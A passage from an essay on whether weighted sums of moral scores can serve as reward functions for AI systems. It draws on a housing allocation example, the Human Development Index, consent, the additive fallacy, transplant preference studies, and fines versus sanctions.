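| The zero of each score separately, and one unit shared by all | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| The unit of each score separately, with true zeros | Weighted geometric mean |

Aczél and Roberts (1989) studied how to merge numerical judgements more generally in *On the possible merging functions*. They required the merging method to meet conditions such as returning the same number when all the judgements are identical. In many cases the arithmetic mean was the only method that met the conditions, and in even more cases the geometric mean was the only one.

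The housing scores seem to belong in the first row of the table, because each form has its own arbitrary unit and zero. The city would then have to choose one score to follow. But a defender of weighted sums can reply that the weights can change when a unit does. Scientists who combine phosphorus and nitrogen know that a kiloton of phosphorus does about ten times as much damage as a kiloton of nitrogen, and they adjust the weights to suit the unit. Swing weighting lets a council do the same by judgement. This is a good reply, but somebody has to supply the exchange rate and revise it whenever the form changes.

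Switching to a geometric mean doesn't remove the need for judgement either. With the original housing scores and weights, A gets 5.84 and B gets 6.24, so B, the lawful option, ranks first. But a geometric mean requires a true zero, which a compliance form doesn't have. If the city adds 2 to every compliance score, so that the form runs from 2 to 12, A gets 6.71 and B gets 6.49, so A ranks first.

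### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one number for each country. The programme converts each measure to a score between 0 and 1. Until 2010, it took the arithmetic mean of the three scores, so a gain on one could offset an equal loss on another, whatever the level of either score. It switched to the geometric mean in its 2010 report to avoid this.

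*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. For Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, it was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3 per cent of average income. A policy that raised average income there by 52 cents a year and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's index. The figure was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high.

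The geometric mean produces such results because it depends on proportional changes in the scores. Suppose a very poor country scores 0.020 for income and 0.400 for life expectancy. Raising the income score by 5 per cent, to 0.021, makes up for a fall in the life expectancy score to about 0.381. The gain of 0.001 offsets a loss of about 0.019, whereas under the arithmetic mean it would offset a loss of only 0.001. Ravallion found that the new formula lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. The programme had also changed the upper and lower limits of the scores. That change alone did not cause the large fall, but other limits would have made it smaller.

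Francisco Rodríguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was a mistake. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which would make little sense if trade-offs didn't matter. Ravallion has the stronger argument, because any formula that lets one score make up for another sets a trade-off between them, whether or not anyone calculates it. Ravallion doesn't claim to know the right monetary value of a year of life in Zimbabwe.

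As a remedy, Ravallion proposed using one of a family of indices by Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* reports that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the official index but rank countries less sensibly. Someone designing a reward should therefore check both the trade-offs the reward implies and how it ranks familiar cases.

### What an ethics score measures

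A score can have a sound scale and still measure the wrong thing. In the early 1970s, one index of air pollution added up the mass of every pollutant, and people read the total as a measure of harm. All the masses were in the same unit, so the conclusion that carbon monoxide made up over half of all air pollution was meaningful in the technical sense. But Roberts notes that American health standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and only 330 of nitrogen oxides. When researchers weighted each pollutant by its harmfulness, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2 per cent.

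Social scientists call this the problem of construct validity. A construct is something people can't observe directly, such as intelligence or fairness, and have to infer from what they can observe. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), arguing that many of the harms people attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

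Several of the tests Jacobs and Wallach describe would be useful for the "ethics" line in the housing reward. One checks whether the score covers everything that belongs to the construct. A form with questions about respectful letters and honest reasons, but not about what happens to people who are refused a flat, covers only part of ethics. Another checks whether the score differs enough from measures of other things. If the officer's ethics scores rise and fall with her equity scores, the reward counts equity twice, at a combined weight of 0.4. Jacobs and Wallach add that people disagree about what fairness is, so even careful measurement won't produce a score that everyone accepts.

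Programmers often skip these questions and choose the numbers themselves. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a one-minute delay and not 50. They cite a survey by Knox and colleagues in which the penalty for a self-driving car's collision ranged from −10 to −1,000 across papers. A reader can't tell from the penalty alone how seriously the designer took a crash, because a penalty of 1,000 may be no harsher than one of 10 if the rest of the reward is also a hundred times larger.

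Rigley and colleagues propose building rewards from mathematical models that specialists already trust. For a drone that drops emergency aid, they take published equations that predict deaths, people affected and damage costs from an area's population, size and economic output, and multiply the three predictions together. In 90 experiments on small simulated maps, covering disaster relief, wildlife and medical deliveries, they report that their modelled rewards outperformed rewards they had set by hand. This is limited evidence because the same team wrote both kinds. The drone also gets a fixed 50 points for reaching its destination, so expressing damage in another currency would change how much predicted damage counts relative to arrival. And predicted damage is a doubtful measure of how much good a delivery would do, because aid may help most in a less damaged town that has no other supplies.

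### How consistently people rate

If a score measures something stable, a rater who scores the same case twice should give it roughly the same score. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal, 2025), ten people with degrees judged 25 answers by the language model GPT-4 in two rounds. Those who had done well on a reasoning test repeated 92 per cent of their judgements, compared with 45 per cent for those who had done badly.

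The difference is striking, but the study is too small to support much. The participants judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, which is easier to settle than whether an allocation is ethical. The paper describes the stronger group as high scorers in one place and as legal experts in another. The lower figure is also odd, because people guessing at random on yes-or-no judgements should agree half the time, which is slightly more often than this group did.

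Kharyal and colleagues had people rate simulated robots on two tasks and found substantial differences between participants, although their method still learned better rewards from the ratings than the older method did. They also draw on research showing that people adjust their standards as they go. Early in training, when most behaviour is poor, their system gives raters several classes for bad attempts, which it later merges into one. A housing officer might likewise give an allocation a 6 in January but a 4 in June, after seeing better ones. Two officers may also use the scale differently, which makes it harder for a city to merge their scores.

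A small inconsistency could change the result in the housing example. Option A led by 0.2, which is what one compliance point is worth, so an officer who gave it a 1 instead of a 2 for compliance would have produced a tie. But scores can be consistent without being valid, like the readings from a bathroom scale that are always 5 kilograms too high.

### When rough scores are good enough

Defenders of scoring can accept most of this and point out that a ranking may hold up even if the scores and weights are rough. Welsch suggests testing this by calculating an index many times with different scales and formulas and seeing how often the versions agree. Suppose the city finds an option E that scores 8 for both task and compliance and matches the others on equity and ethics.

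| Weights for task, equity, ethics and compliance | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 6.60 | 6.40 | 7.40 |
| 0.50, 0.15, 0.20, 0.15 | 7.10 | 6.15 | 7.50 |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.60 | 7.40 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.00 | 6.75 | 7.25 |

The order of A and B depends on the weights, so the city shouldn't rely on it. But E comes first whenever the task weight is between a third and six times the compliance weight, a range that includes most weights anyone would propose.

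E can lose its lead if the compliance scores are relabelled in a way that keeps their order. If the labels 2, 8 and 9 become 2, 3 and 10, E's total under the original weights falls to 6.4, while A and B both have 6.6. Only an option that does at least as well as its rivals on every score can't be overtaken this way. But the lawyers probably know more than the order. If they can say that E's compliance is closer to B's than to A's, then with A at 2 and B at 9, E's label must be above 5.5 and its total above 6.9, so it still wins. Raters' scores can therefore support a firm conclusion even when they fall well short of an interval scale.

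Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, ran a check of this kind on a reward for AI agents that do data analysis. The reward weights predictive performance at 0.55, the quality of the code and working process at 0.30, and planning at 0.15. The researchers fixed these weights in advance and later compared 15 sets of weights, including equal weights and some that dropped a component, with 120 runs for each. The agents' average final quality was 0.521 under the original weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 under the others. No alternative differed from the original by more than chance could explain, though 120 runs could miss a modest difference.

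The team also recalculated the rewards for 3,360 completed runs using other weights, without changing what the agents had done. This takes less computation than retraining, but it can't show how a system would behave if it had trained on those weights. A city would need to retrain its housing system to find out. Within each task, rewards during the work were only weakly related to final quality, whichever weights were used. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the average correlation was 0.176 with the original weights and ranged from 0.050 to 0.239 with the others.

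Tsymbalov and colleagues could discover this because they had test data that the agents never saw. The city has no comparable set of correct answers for ethics, but it could compare the scores with the outcomes of later appeals, or have a second officer rescore a sample of cases without seeing the first officer's scores.

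## Whether moral considerations add up

Even with better scores, the city might be wrong to multiply each one by a fixed weight and add the results. Philosophers distinguish contributory judgements, which only feed into a verdict, from overall judgements, which are the verdict. Knoks and Slavkovik recommend this distinction to designers of moral agents. An equity score of 6 is a contributory judgement, and the weighted total is an overall one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes that principles about single features give us each feature's contribution, but we still have to work out how the contributions add up. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine them, but the fact that each consideration matters is not enough to justify using one.

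### What fixed weights assume

In the housing reward, one more equity point always adds 0.2, whether compliance is 2 or 9. The main assumption behind this is what economists call preferential independence. A group of considerations is preferentially independent of the rest if people's ranking of options that differ only within that group stays the same, whatever levels the options share on everything else. Suppose the officer would give up two task points for one equity point when compliance is 9. If task and equity are preferentially independent of compliance and ethics, she will accept the same exchange when compliance is 2.

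The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is almost all a sum needs. Suppose at least three considerations matter, the person's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and every group of considerations is preferentially independent of the others. Functions v₁ to vₖ then exist for which the total

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₖ(xₖ)

ranks all options as she does. Here x₁ to xₖ are the option's levels on the k considerations. With only two considerations, a further condition is necessary. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the idea into a practical test in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. An analyst asks for a trade-off between two considerations, changes the level of a third, and asks again. If the answer changes, the considerations don't add up in their present form.

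Debreu's functions may be curved, so someone can think that raising equity from 1 to 2 matters more than raising it from 8 to 9 and still satisfy his condition. Fixed weights on the raw scores rule this out, because they make every extra point of equity count the same. A person can therefore reject the city's formula and still accept that moral considerations add up.

Training also ranks policies by their average reward, which adds an assumption about chance. Suppose one policy is equally likely to give a neighbourhood 10 for both task and equity or 0 for both. Another is equally likely to give it 10 for task and 0 for equity, or the reverse. Both policies average 5 on each score, so they tie under any fixed weights. An officer who wants every neighbourhood to get something would prefer the second policy, and one who thinks a high task score is worth little without equity might prefer the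 first. Both preferences violate what Keeney and Raiffa call additive independence, the assumption that such policies always tie.

### When consent changes what counts

Consent is a clear case in which moral considerations do not simply add up. Suppose a city can fit flats with sensors that call for help when a tenant falls. It gives a single hallway sensor a coverage score of 2 and sensors in every room a score of 8. The wider coverage is better if the tenant has agreed, but if she has refused, it is no benefit, and most people would call it worse because the sensors monitor more of her home.

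| | Hallway only | Every room |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant agreed | Worse | Better |
| Tenant refused | No worse, and probably better | No better, and probably worse |

If a reward puts a fixed weight on coverage, the extra rooms add six times that weight in both rows. A positive weight therefore rewards the system for watching more of the home of someone who said no, while a weight of zero gives it no credit for a real benefit to someone who said yes. Adding a heavily weighted score for consent doesn't help, because that score is the same for both options in each row.

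The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls a consideration like consent an enabler. Consent need not be a reason to install the sensors, but it allows the protection they give to count as one. Other considerations disable, intensify or weaken a reason. For example, a tenant's history of falls might intensify the case for wide coverage. Hooker argues that Dancy's distinction between reasons and these other roles is unnecessary. One could instead say that the reason for the sensors was always that they protect someone who wants protection. Both descriptions lead to the same judgements about the tenants, and under both, a fixed weight on coverage alone gives the wrong result.

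### The additive fallacy and holism about reasons

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels used this method to question the view that killing a patient is worse than letting one die. He imagined a man who drowns his cousin, and another who sets out to drown his cousin but finds him already drowning and stands by.

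1. The cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets someone die.
2. Neither man's conduct is morally worse than the other's.
3. A difference that doesn't matter in one pair of cases doesn't matter in any.
4. Killing is therefore no worse than letting die in cases of euthanasia either.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) reports Kagan's objection, from *The additive fallacy* (1988), that arguments of this kind covertly assume that value is additive. If considerations add up, killing contributes the same amount to every case, so if it contributes nothing in one pair of cases, it contributes nothing in any. If they combine in some other way, killing could make no difference when comparing two villains but a large difference when comparing two doctors. The objection leaves open whether considerations add up, but it means that anyone who generalises from a single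 comparison must give a reason for thinking that they do.

The same problem arises when organisations ask people for weights. The US transplant network asks the public to compare attributes, such as blood type and distance, that it uses to decide who gets an organ. Participants choose the more important attribute "if all else is considered equal", according to an official description quoted in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). Their answers yield general weights only if the relative importance of the attributes stays the same whatever the other facts of the case are. Someone who thinks distance matters more for an urgent patient than for a stable one has no single answer.

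Dancy defends a more radical view, called holism about reasons. Applied to weighted sums, it leads to this argument.

1. A fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it, or not count at all, in another.
2. The direction and strength of a reason therefore depend on the rest of the situation.
3. A fixed weight gives a fact the same direction and strength in every situation.
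4. No sum of such facts with fixed weights can therefore be right in every situation.

In one of Dancy's examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. He thinks that any fact, or almost any, can count differently in different cases. According to a review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this claim is hard to discuss without many detailed examples and readers who share the author's intuitions about them. Critics reply that some facts always count the same way, and that an act's causing an animal to suffer always counts against it.

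But the argument about weights doesn't depend on Dancy's full claim. If just one consideration in a reward changes direction, as coverage does, its fixed weight will be wrong in some situations. A fixed weight may also be wrong for a fact that always counts against an act, because that fact may count more in some situations than in others.

Holism is still compatible with a kind of addition. The officer could judge how strong each reason is in the case before her and then add up the strengths. A designer can't do this for her in advance, because the strengths would differ in the next case.

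### Writing interactions into the scores

Defenders of sums reply that such examples only show that someone added the wrong things. The city could replace the coverage score with one for coverage the tenant has agreed to. This score equals coverage multiplied by 1 if she consents and by 0 if she doesn't, so the extra rooms add 6 points only if she consents. Another score could subtract points for coverage she has refused. With these two scores, fixed weights rank the sensors correctly for every tenant.

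Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, examines the limits of this reply. In his version of the additive model, a fact counts towards an act if the fact holds and equally against the act if it doesn't, and we ought to act if the total is high enough. In one of his examples, a bomb has a switch in London and another in Chicago. It explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions, and both are now up. A villain in each city plans to flip the local switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do.

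No weights produce this pattern. If the facts about the villains have weights w₁ and w₂, the total is w₁ + w₂ when both get past and −(w₁ + w₂) when neither does. Both totals would have to be negative, which is impossible because one is the opposite of the other. Keeling doesn't think the example refutes the model, because a defender can say that the reason to panic is that the bomb will explode. On this view, the villains' movements matter only because they cause the explosion, and the model only has to add up ultimate reasons, which don't derive from other reasons.

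The philosopher Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for thinking systematically about value. On his view, if the things we say we ultimately value don't add up, we should revise the list until they do. For example, many people think it good that a virtuous person is happy but bad that a vicious one is, so happiness seems to have no fixed value. Schwarz suggests that we instead value people getting what they deserve.

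Keeling thinks a different problem is more serious. Sometimes either of two facts is enough to require an act, and sometimes both are needed. In his model, an act is required when the total is above zero. If either fact is enough, each must outweigh the absence of the other, so each fact's weight must be larger than the other's, which is impossible. If a total of exactly zero also counts as enough, equal weights solve this, but the model then can't represent cases that require both facts. Keeling argues that no plausible change to the model avoids the dilemma.

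A reward designer can handle such cases easily, though, because a reward compares an act with its alternatives and can give doing nothing its own score. Suppose each fact adds 1 to the act's score when it holds and 0 otherwise. Either fact is then enough to make the act score higher than doing nothing if doing nothing scores 0.5, while both are needed if it scores 1.5. The bomb example is harder because no score for doing nothing produces the right pattern from those two facts, so the reward needs a new feature, such as whether the switches will differ.

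Brown shows how much a defender of the view that moral considerations add up can achieve by choosing new features. Suppose a virtuous person's life is worth 6 if she is happy and 2 if unhappy, while a vicious person's is worth 0 if she is happy and 1 if unhappy. The following values, calculated by Brown's method, can be added to give all four numbers.

| What is true of the person | Value |
|---|---|
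| Not both virtuous and happy | −3 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 1 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 3 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |

The last three statements are true of someone who is virtuous and happy, so her life gets 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. The life of someone vicious and happy gets −3 + 1 + 2 = 0. Brown argues that additivity places almost no constraint on how we rank whole situations if we may assign any values we like to parts of this kind. He concludes that additivity is a significant claim only if the parts can exist independently, as the parts of a bicycle can, whereas nobody's life could consist only of not being both vicious and happy.

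This result helps designers who want a reward to fit the officer's verdicts, but it weakens the claim that the weights express the city's values. A weight of 3 on "not both vicious and happy" makes no sense without an explanation of the other three. In the sensor example, a multiplication expresses the judgement that consent decides whether coverage counts, so a councillor who reads only the list of weights won't find that judgement.

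The number of possible interactions also grows quickly as considerations are added. Four yes-or-no considerations have 16 combinations. A formula with a constant and a weight for each consideration, pair and larger group can reproduce any values given to those combinations, but it needs 15 weights, and ten considerations would need 1,023. Somebody still has to judge the combinations before choosing the weights. If the designer includes only a few interactions, the formula stays readable, but its accuracy depends on whether those are the ones that matter.

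### Counting the same wrong several times

The housing reward has separate scores for equity, ethics and compliance, and one act can lower all three. Suppose a landlord refuses applicants with foreign names, which lowers each score by 4 points. With a weight of 0.2 on each score, the reward falls by 2.4. If the discrimination lowered only one score, the reward would fall by 0.8.

The difference could change the decision. If working with this landlord raises the task score by 4, the reward gains 1.6. That is more than the 0.8 lost if his conduct counts once, but less than the 2.4 lost if it counts three times. The system avoids the landlord only because the form counts his conduct three times. An unrelated breach, such as failing to keep legally required records, might lower only the compliance score, also by 4 points. The system would accept that breach for the same gain in task score.

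Brown shows why overlap is a problem with an extreme example, adding a fact to itself. If the value of two facts together were always the sum of their separate values, the fact's value would double, although nothing in the world had changed. Only zero equals its own double, so every fact would have a value of zero. To avoid this, he counts the first fact in full and then only the part of the second that doesn't overlap with it. The officer could similarly score discrimination under equity and leave it out of the ethics and compliance scores.

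But three deductions are sometimes correct. The landlord puts some applicants at a disadvantage, he insults them, and he breaks a law that the city has its own duty to uphold. If these are separate wrongs, each deserves its own deduction. If the insult and the illegality matter only because the treatment is unfair, one deduction is enough. The scores are the same either way, so the designer has to ask the officer for her reasons before deciding how many lines the form should have. Lowering all three weights would be a poor compromise, because it would also lower the penalty for missing records.

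### A policy that no weights select

Even when considerations are independent and nothing is counted twice, a weighted sum can be unable to pick a policy that people want. In the example from the dispute over scalar reward, a balanced policy scores (4, 4) on task and equity, while two lopsided policies score (10, 0) and (0, 10). No weights could make the balanced policy beat both of the lopsided ones.

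On a graph with task on one axis and equity on the other, the straight line joining the two lopsided policies passes through (5, 5). The point (4, 4) lies below that line. A balanced policy worth (6, 6) would lie above it and win with any task weight between 0.4 and 0.6. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that linear weights can reach only policies on the outer boundary, or convex hull, of what is achievable. They miss any policy that lies in a dent, even if no other single policy is better on both scores.

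Tossing a coin to choose between the two lopsided policies also gives (5, 5) on average, so a city that can do this and cares only about averages loses nothing by using the weighted sum. A repairs department that handles hundreds of small jobs comes close to this. It could alternate daily between the policy that favours task and the one that favours equity, so nobody would be subject to either for long.

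The loss is real where such mixing is impossible or unacceptable. A city designing its only shelter can build it only once, so a coin toss would leave it with a building that scores 0 on something important. The law may also require the city to apply one published rule to everyone. Even where a toss is possible, people may object to deciding a serious matter by chance, whatever the averages are.

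A designer could instead reward the product of the two scores, which gives the lopsided policies 0 and the balanced one 16. For the coin toss, multiplying the average scores gives 25, while multiplying the scores for each outcome and then averaging gives 0. A city that cares about each result needs the second calculation.

### How people trade one value for another

Experiments can partly answer whether people's own judgements fit a sum. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2022) asked people about an imaginary war in which killing some civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. The number of civilian deaths needed to save soldiers varied between scenarios, and people could choose either extreme or a compromise. Many did compromise, and their judgements were broadly consistent in the sense that economists use. Choices that are consistent in this way fit some utility function, so moral intuitions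 can be orderly enough for a single number to represent them.

But a utility function need not be a weighted sum, and the compromises suggest that it often isn't. If each civilian death saves the same number of soldiers, a person with fixed weights should accept either no civilian deaths or as many as possible, unless the two sides balance exactly. Accepting a number in between makes sense if each further civilian death weighs more than the last. The considerations are still added together in that case, but with curved functions like Debreu's. People's judgements also changed with other morally relevant facts, such as whether those involved had taken part willingly, so it is doubtful that weights from one scenario would suit another.

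The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what he calls taboo trade-offs, which are exchanges that people refuse to consider. In a study that he and colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a boy's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. They were outraged if he chose the other needs. Even if he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he deliberated at length than if he decided quickly. When he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

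These participants thought it was wrong to have an exchange rate between a child's life and money at all. A reward that put a weight on each would have such a rate. But hospital budgets can't cover everything, and better equipment might save other children. The reactions are better evidence of what people expect of a decent administrator than of which way of spending the money is better.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about who should receive a kidney. Participants gave different weight to facts about the patients, which a sum can represent by using separate weights for each participant. They also used rules of thumb, changed their minds, and were sometimes unsure of their answers. A sum fits these findings less well, since someone who follows a simple rule may ignore most of the facts. Twenty interviews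 can show that people reason in these ways, but not how often a weighted sum would predict the wrong choice.

The best evidence that moral considerations add up comes from a study of heart transplants by Zilberstein and colleagues. Participants judged which of two results for the whole transplant system was better, whereas most earlier surveys had people choose which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues reasoned that people should choose the ends and an algorithm should find the means. Participants saw six figures for each result, including life years gained per donor and the share of disadvantaged patients who got a heart, and could answer that the two results were too close to call.

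The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered an average of 40 questions each, and the algorithm fitted weights to each person's answers. It then predicted their answers to ten new questions with 75.8 per cent accuracy, or 80 per cent excluding answers that were too close to call. Three language models made predictions for the 13 people who had also explained their choices in writing. These models could have detected interactions that a weighted sum misses, but the best got 79.2 per cent right, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weighted sum.

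This is fairly good evidence that a sum approximates how people compare such results, but weaker evidence that their values are additive. Zilberstein and colleagues assumed a weighted sum from the start, partly because they could prove that finding the best option for people with arbitrary preferences may require a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The wrong predictions might come from careless answers or from real interactions between objectives, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes. A more direct test would be to ask people for the same trade-off at different levels of the other objectives, as Keeney and Raiffa recommend. The language models may also have done worse because they are poor at predicting individuals.

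The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on the result. They used records from January to March 2019 and tested the policy in a simulation of the rest of that year. The table compares it with the current US policy and with one that always picks the patient who would gain the most life years.

| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Life years only | Trained policy |
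|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
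| Share of the best possible total | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The best possible total is what a planner who knew the future could have achieved. The trained policy does better than the current one on everything except distance, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the exact weights. It also treats both disadvantaged groups better than the policy based on life years alone, although this adds only 0.03 to its share of the best possible total. These shares measure success by the participants' average weighted sum, so they can't show whether a sum was the right measure.

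The six objectives also overlap. A transplant for a hard-to-match patient from a poor area can raise three of the rates at once. The overlap is less of a problem here than in the housing reward, because the participants saw all six figures side by side and could allow for it when they chose. If the network copied one of the weights into a reward with different objectives, that allowance would be lost.

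Other researchers use methods that assume moral considerations add up. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's values are fixed weights on separate scores, and call this a utilitarian view of values as different sources of good. They keep the scores in a vector and learn a different set of weights for each group of people. This allows for disagreement between groups, but it can't represent the view that consent changes what coverage is worth, unless one of the scores already includes consent.

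### What happens when the stakes rise

A sum that fits ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an assistant that must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct, for example by sending a document or withholding it. The urgency of the request, u, counts towards sending it, and the sensitivity of the contents, s, counts against. The assistant sends the document with probability

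P(send) = 1 / (1 + exp(bs − au))

where a and b are fixed weights. Brennan and colleagues prove that if a is above zero, the probability rises towards 1 as the request becomes more urgent, however sensitive the document is. This happens even in situations where people never approve of sending it. If a is zero, urgency has no influence, but the probability can then never exceed one half, so the assistant is too reluctant in situations where people usually approve.

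No choice of weights removes the problem. Brennan and colleagues judge a policy by how fast its copies would multiply if people kept the copies whose actions they rewarded and discarded the rest. They prove that, under mild conditions, one pair of weights is better than all others by this measure. The policy it produces still falls short of the ideal one if there is any situation where people never reward completing the task.

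In the numerical example, urgency and sensitivity each run from 0.25 to 3, and people never approve of sending a document with a sensitivity of 2 or more. The best weights are 2.18 for urgency and 2.98 for sensitivity. For a document with a sensitivity of 2.5, the formula gives a probability of approval of about 0.5 per cent at an urgency of 1 and 29 per cent at an urgency of 3. At an urgency of 5, which is outside the example's range, it gives 97 per cent.

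Brennan and colleagues compare this with an assistant that keeps a separate record for each situation and sends the document as often as people have rewarded sending it there. After 20,000 rounds, its shortfall in growth was about one-fifteenth that of the best fixed weights. Urgency can't affect its decisions, because its records contain only how often people approved. But it reproduces whatever people reward, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what people ought to value. In its basic form, it also has to rely solely on its initial assumption in a situation it hasn't encountered before.

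The result is evidence against fixed weights on urgency and sensitivity, not against using a single number. Brennan and colleagues point out that the more successful assistant can also work from a single score for each action. If people approved of sending the document in 30 cases out of 100, scores of log 30 for sending and log 70 for withholding make the assistant send it about 30 per cent of the time. A designer who preferred fixed weights could add a feature for situations in which people never approve, with a penalty larger than any possible gain from urgency, but would need to know which situations those are and how urgent a request could become.

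## Compliance: prohibitions written as penalties

A penalty larger than any possible gain is also the obvious remedy for the housing reward, which favours the unlawful option A. A wins because the weights let one task point offset two compliance points, so its lead of 4 on task outweighs B's lead of 7 on compliance. Bao and colleagues call this hierarchical collapse, in which a high enough score for usefulness offsets a severe violation. The trade-off follows from adding the two scores, though nobody at the city decided that well-matched flats excuse breaking the law.

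Raising the compliance weight to 0.23 would put B ahead, but an unlawful option with one more task point than A would then score higher than B. A designer who keeps adjusting the weight is trying to decide how many task points would justify a breach, and the city's lawyers may think that no gain in task points could justify one.

### Prices and sanctions

A price is the cost of doing something permitted, while a sanction is a punishment for doing something forbidden, though the amount of money can be the same. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* contrasts parking fines, which many drivers treat as the cost of a convenient space, with fines for drunk driving, which punish an act that nobody should commit.

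Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) recommends prices where officials can measure the harm an act does, and sanctions where they know how people should behave but can't put a figure on the harm. Housing law fits the second description. Lawyers can tell the city which allocations are unlawful, but not how many well-matched flats would offset a breach. A weighted sum requires that figure, and it treats a breach as a deduction like the one for a long journey to work.

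*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a study of what happens when people start paying for breaking a norm they had been following. It took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Six of the ten centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the next twelve weeks, lateness at those six rose to nearly twice its earlier level, and it didn't fall when they dropped the fine.

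A popular explanation is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues set out to test this with online surveys in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Gneezy and Rustichini also emphasise information. Before the fine, the agreement between parents and centres didn't specify what would happen to latecomers, so parents might have feared something worse than a small fine.

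A commenter on *freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that lateness varied a lot from week to week at some centres, so the experiment's four-week baseline may be too short to show what was normal. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) that they had only weekly averages for each centre, which can't show which parents changed their behaviour. A French city later got the opposite result with a fine. It involved parents in designing the fine, explained the burden that lateness put on staff, tied the amount to income and the length of the delay, and kept exclusion as a last resort. Payments may therefore work as sanctions when people understand them that way, although the two schemes differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

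Only part of this applies to a learning system, which has no guilt for a fine to replace. But if only the penalty discourages breaches in its training, the system resembles a parent who complies only because of the fine, and it will commit a breach whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

### Recasting prohibitions as rankings

Some philosophers think forbidding an act and ranking it low differ less than this. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To consequentialise another moral theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one gives the same verdicts as that theory. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argue that this is possible for any plausible theory.

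Suppose a theory forbids the city from breaking the law. We count the act as part of its outcome, so that one outcome is "the family has a flat and the city broke the law to provide it". We then rank every outcome of a permitted act above every outcome of a forbidden one. An agent who always brings about the highest-ranked outcome will never do anything the theory forbids.

Campbell Brown replies in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method works for every theory only if almost anything can count as a ranking of outcomes. He thinks consequentialism requires the same ranking for everyone. A theory that forbids you to break one promise even to stop five other people breaking theirs can't meet this condition, because you must rank your own broken promise below their five, while each of them must do the reverse. Brown also argues that no ranking can express a moral dilemma. Under some theories,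 someone who has made two incompatible promises acts wrongly whatever she does, but any ranking makes one of her options at least as good as the other. Finally, he requires a theory's verdicts on different sets of options to be consistent with each other.

A reward designer can easily avoid the condition about sharing a ranking by penalising only the system's own breaches. Dilemmas are harder to handle, because a system trained to maximise reward treats the best available option as the one to take even when every option is unlawful.

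Another objection is that the recast theory can identify forbidden acts correctly without explaining why they are forbidden. If an outcome ranks low only because it contains a forbidden act, its rank can't be the reason the act is forbidden. Portmore wants to preserve an idea he finds compelling, that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome. Even if he succeeds, the designer gains little, because building the ranking requires a complete list of what the law permits.

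### Side constraints

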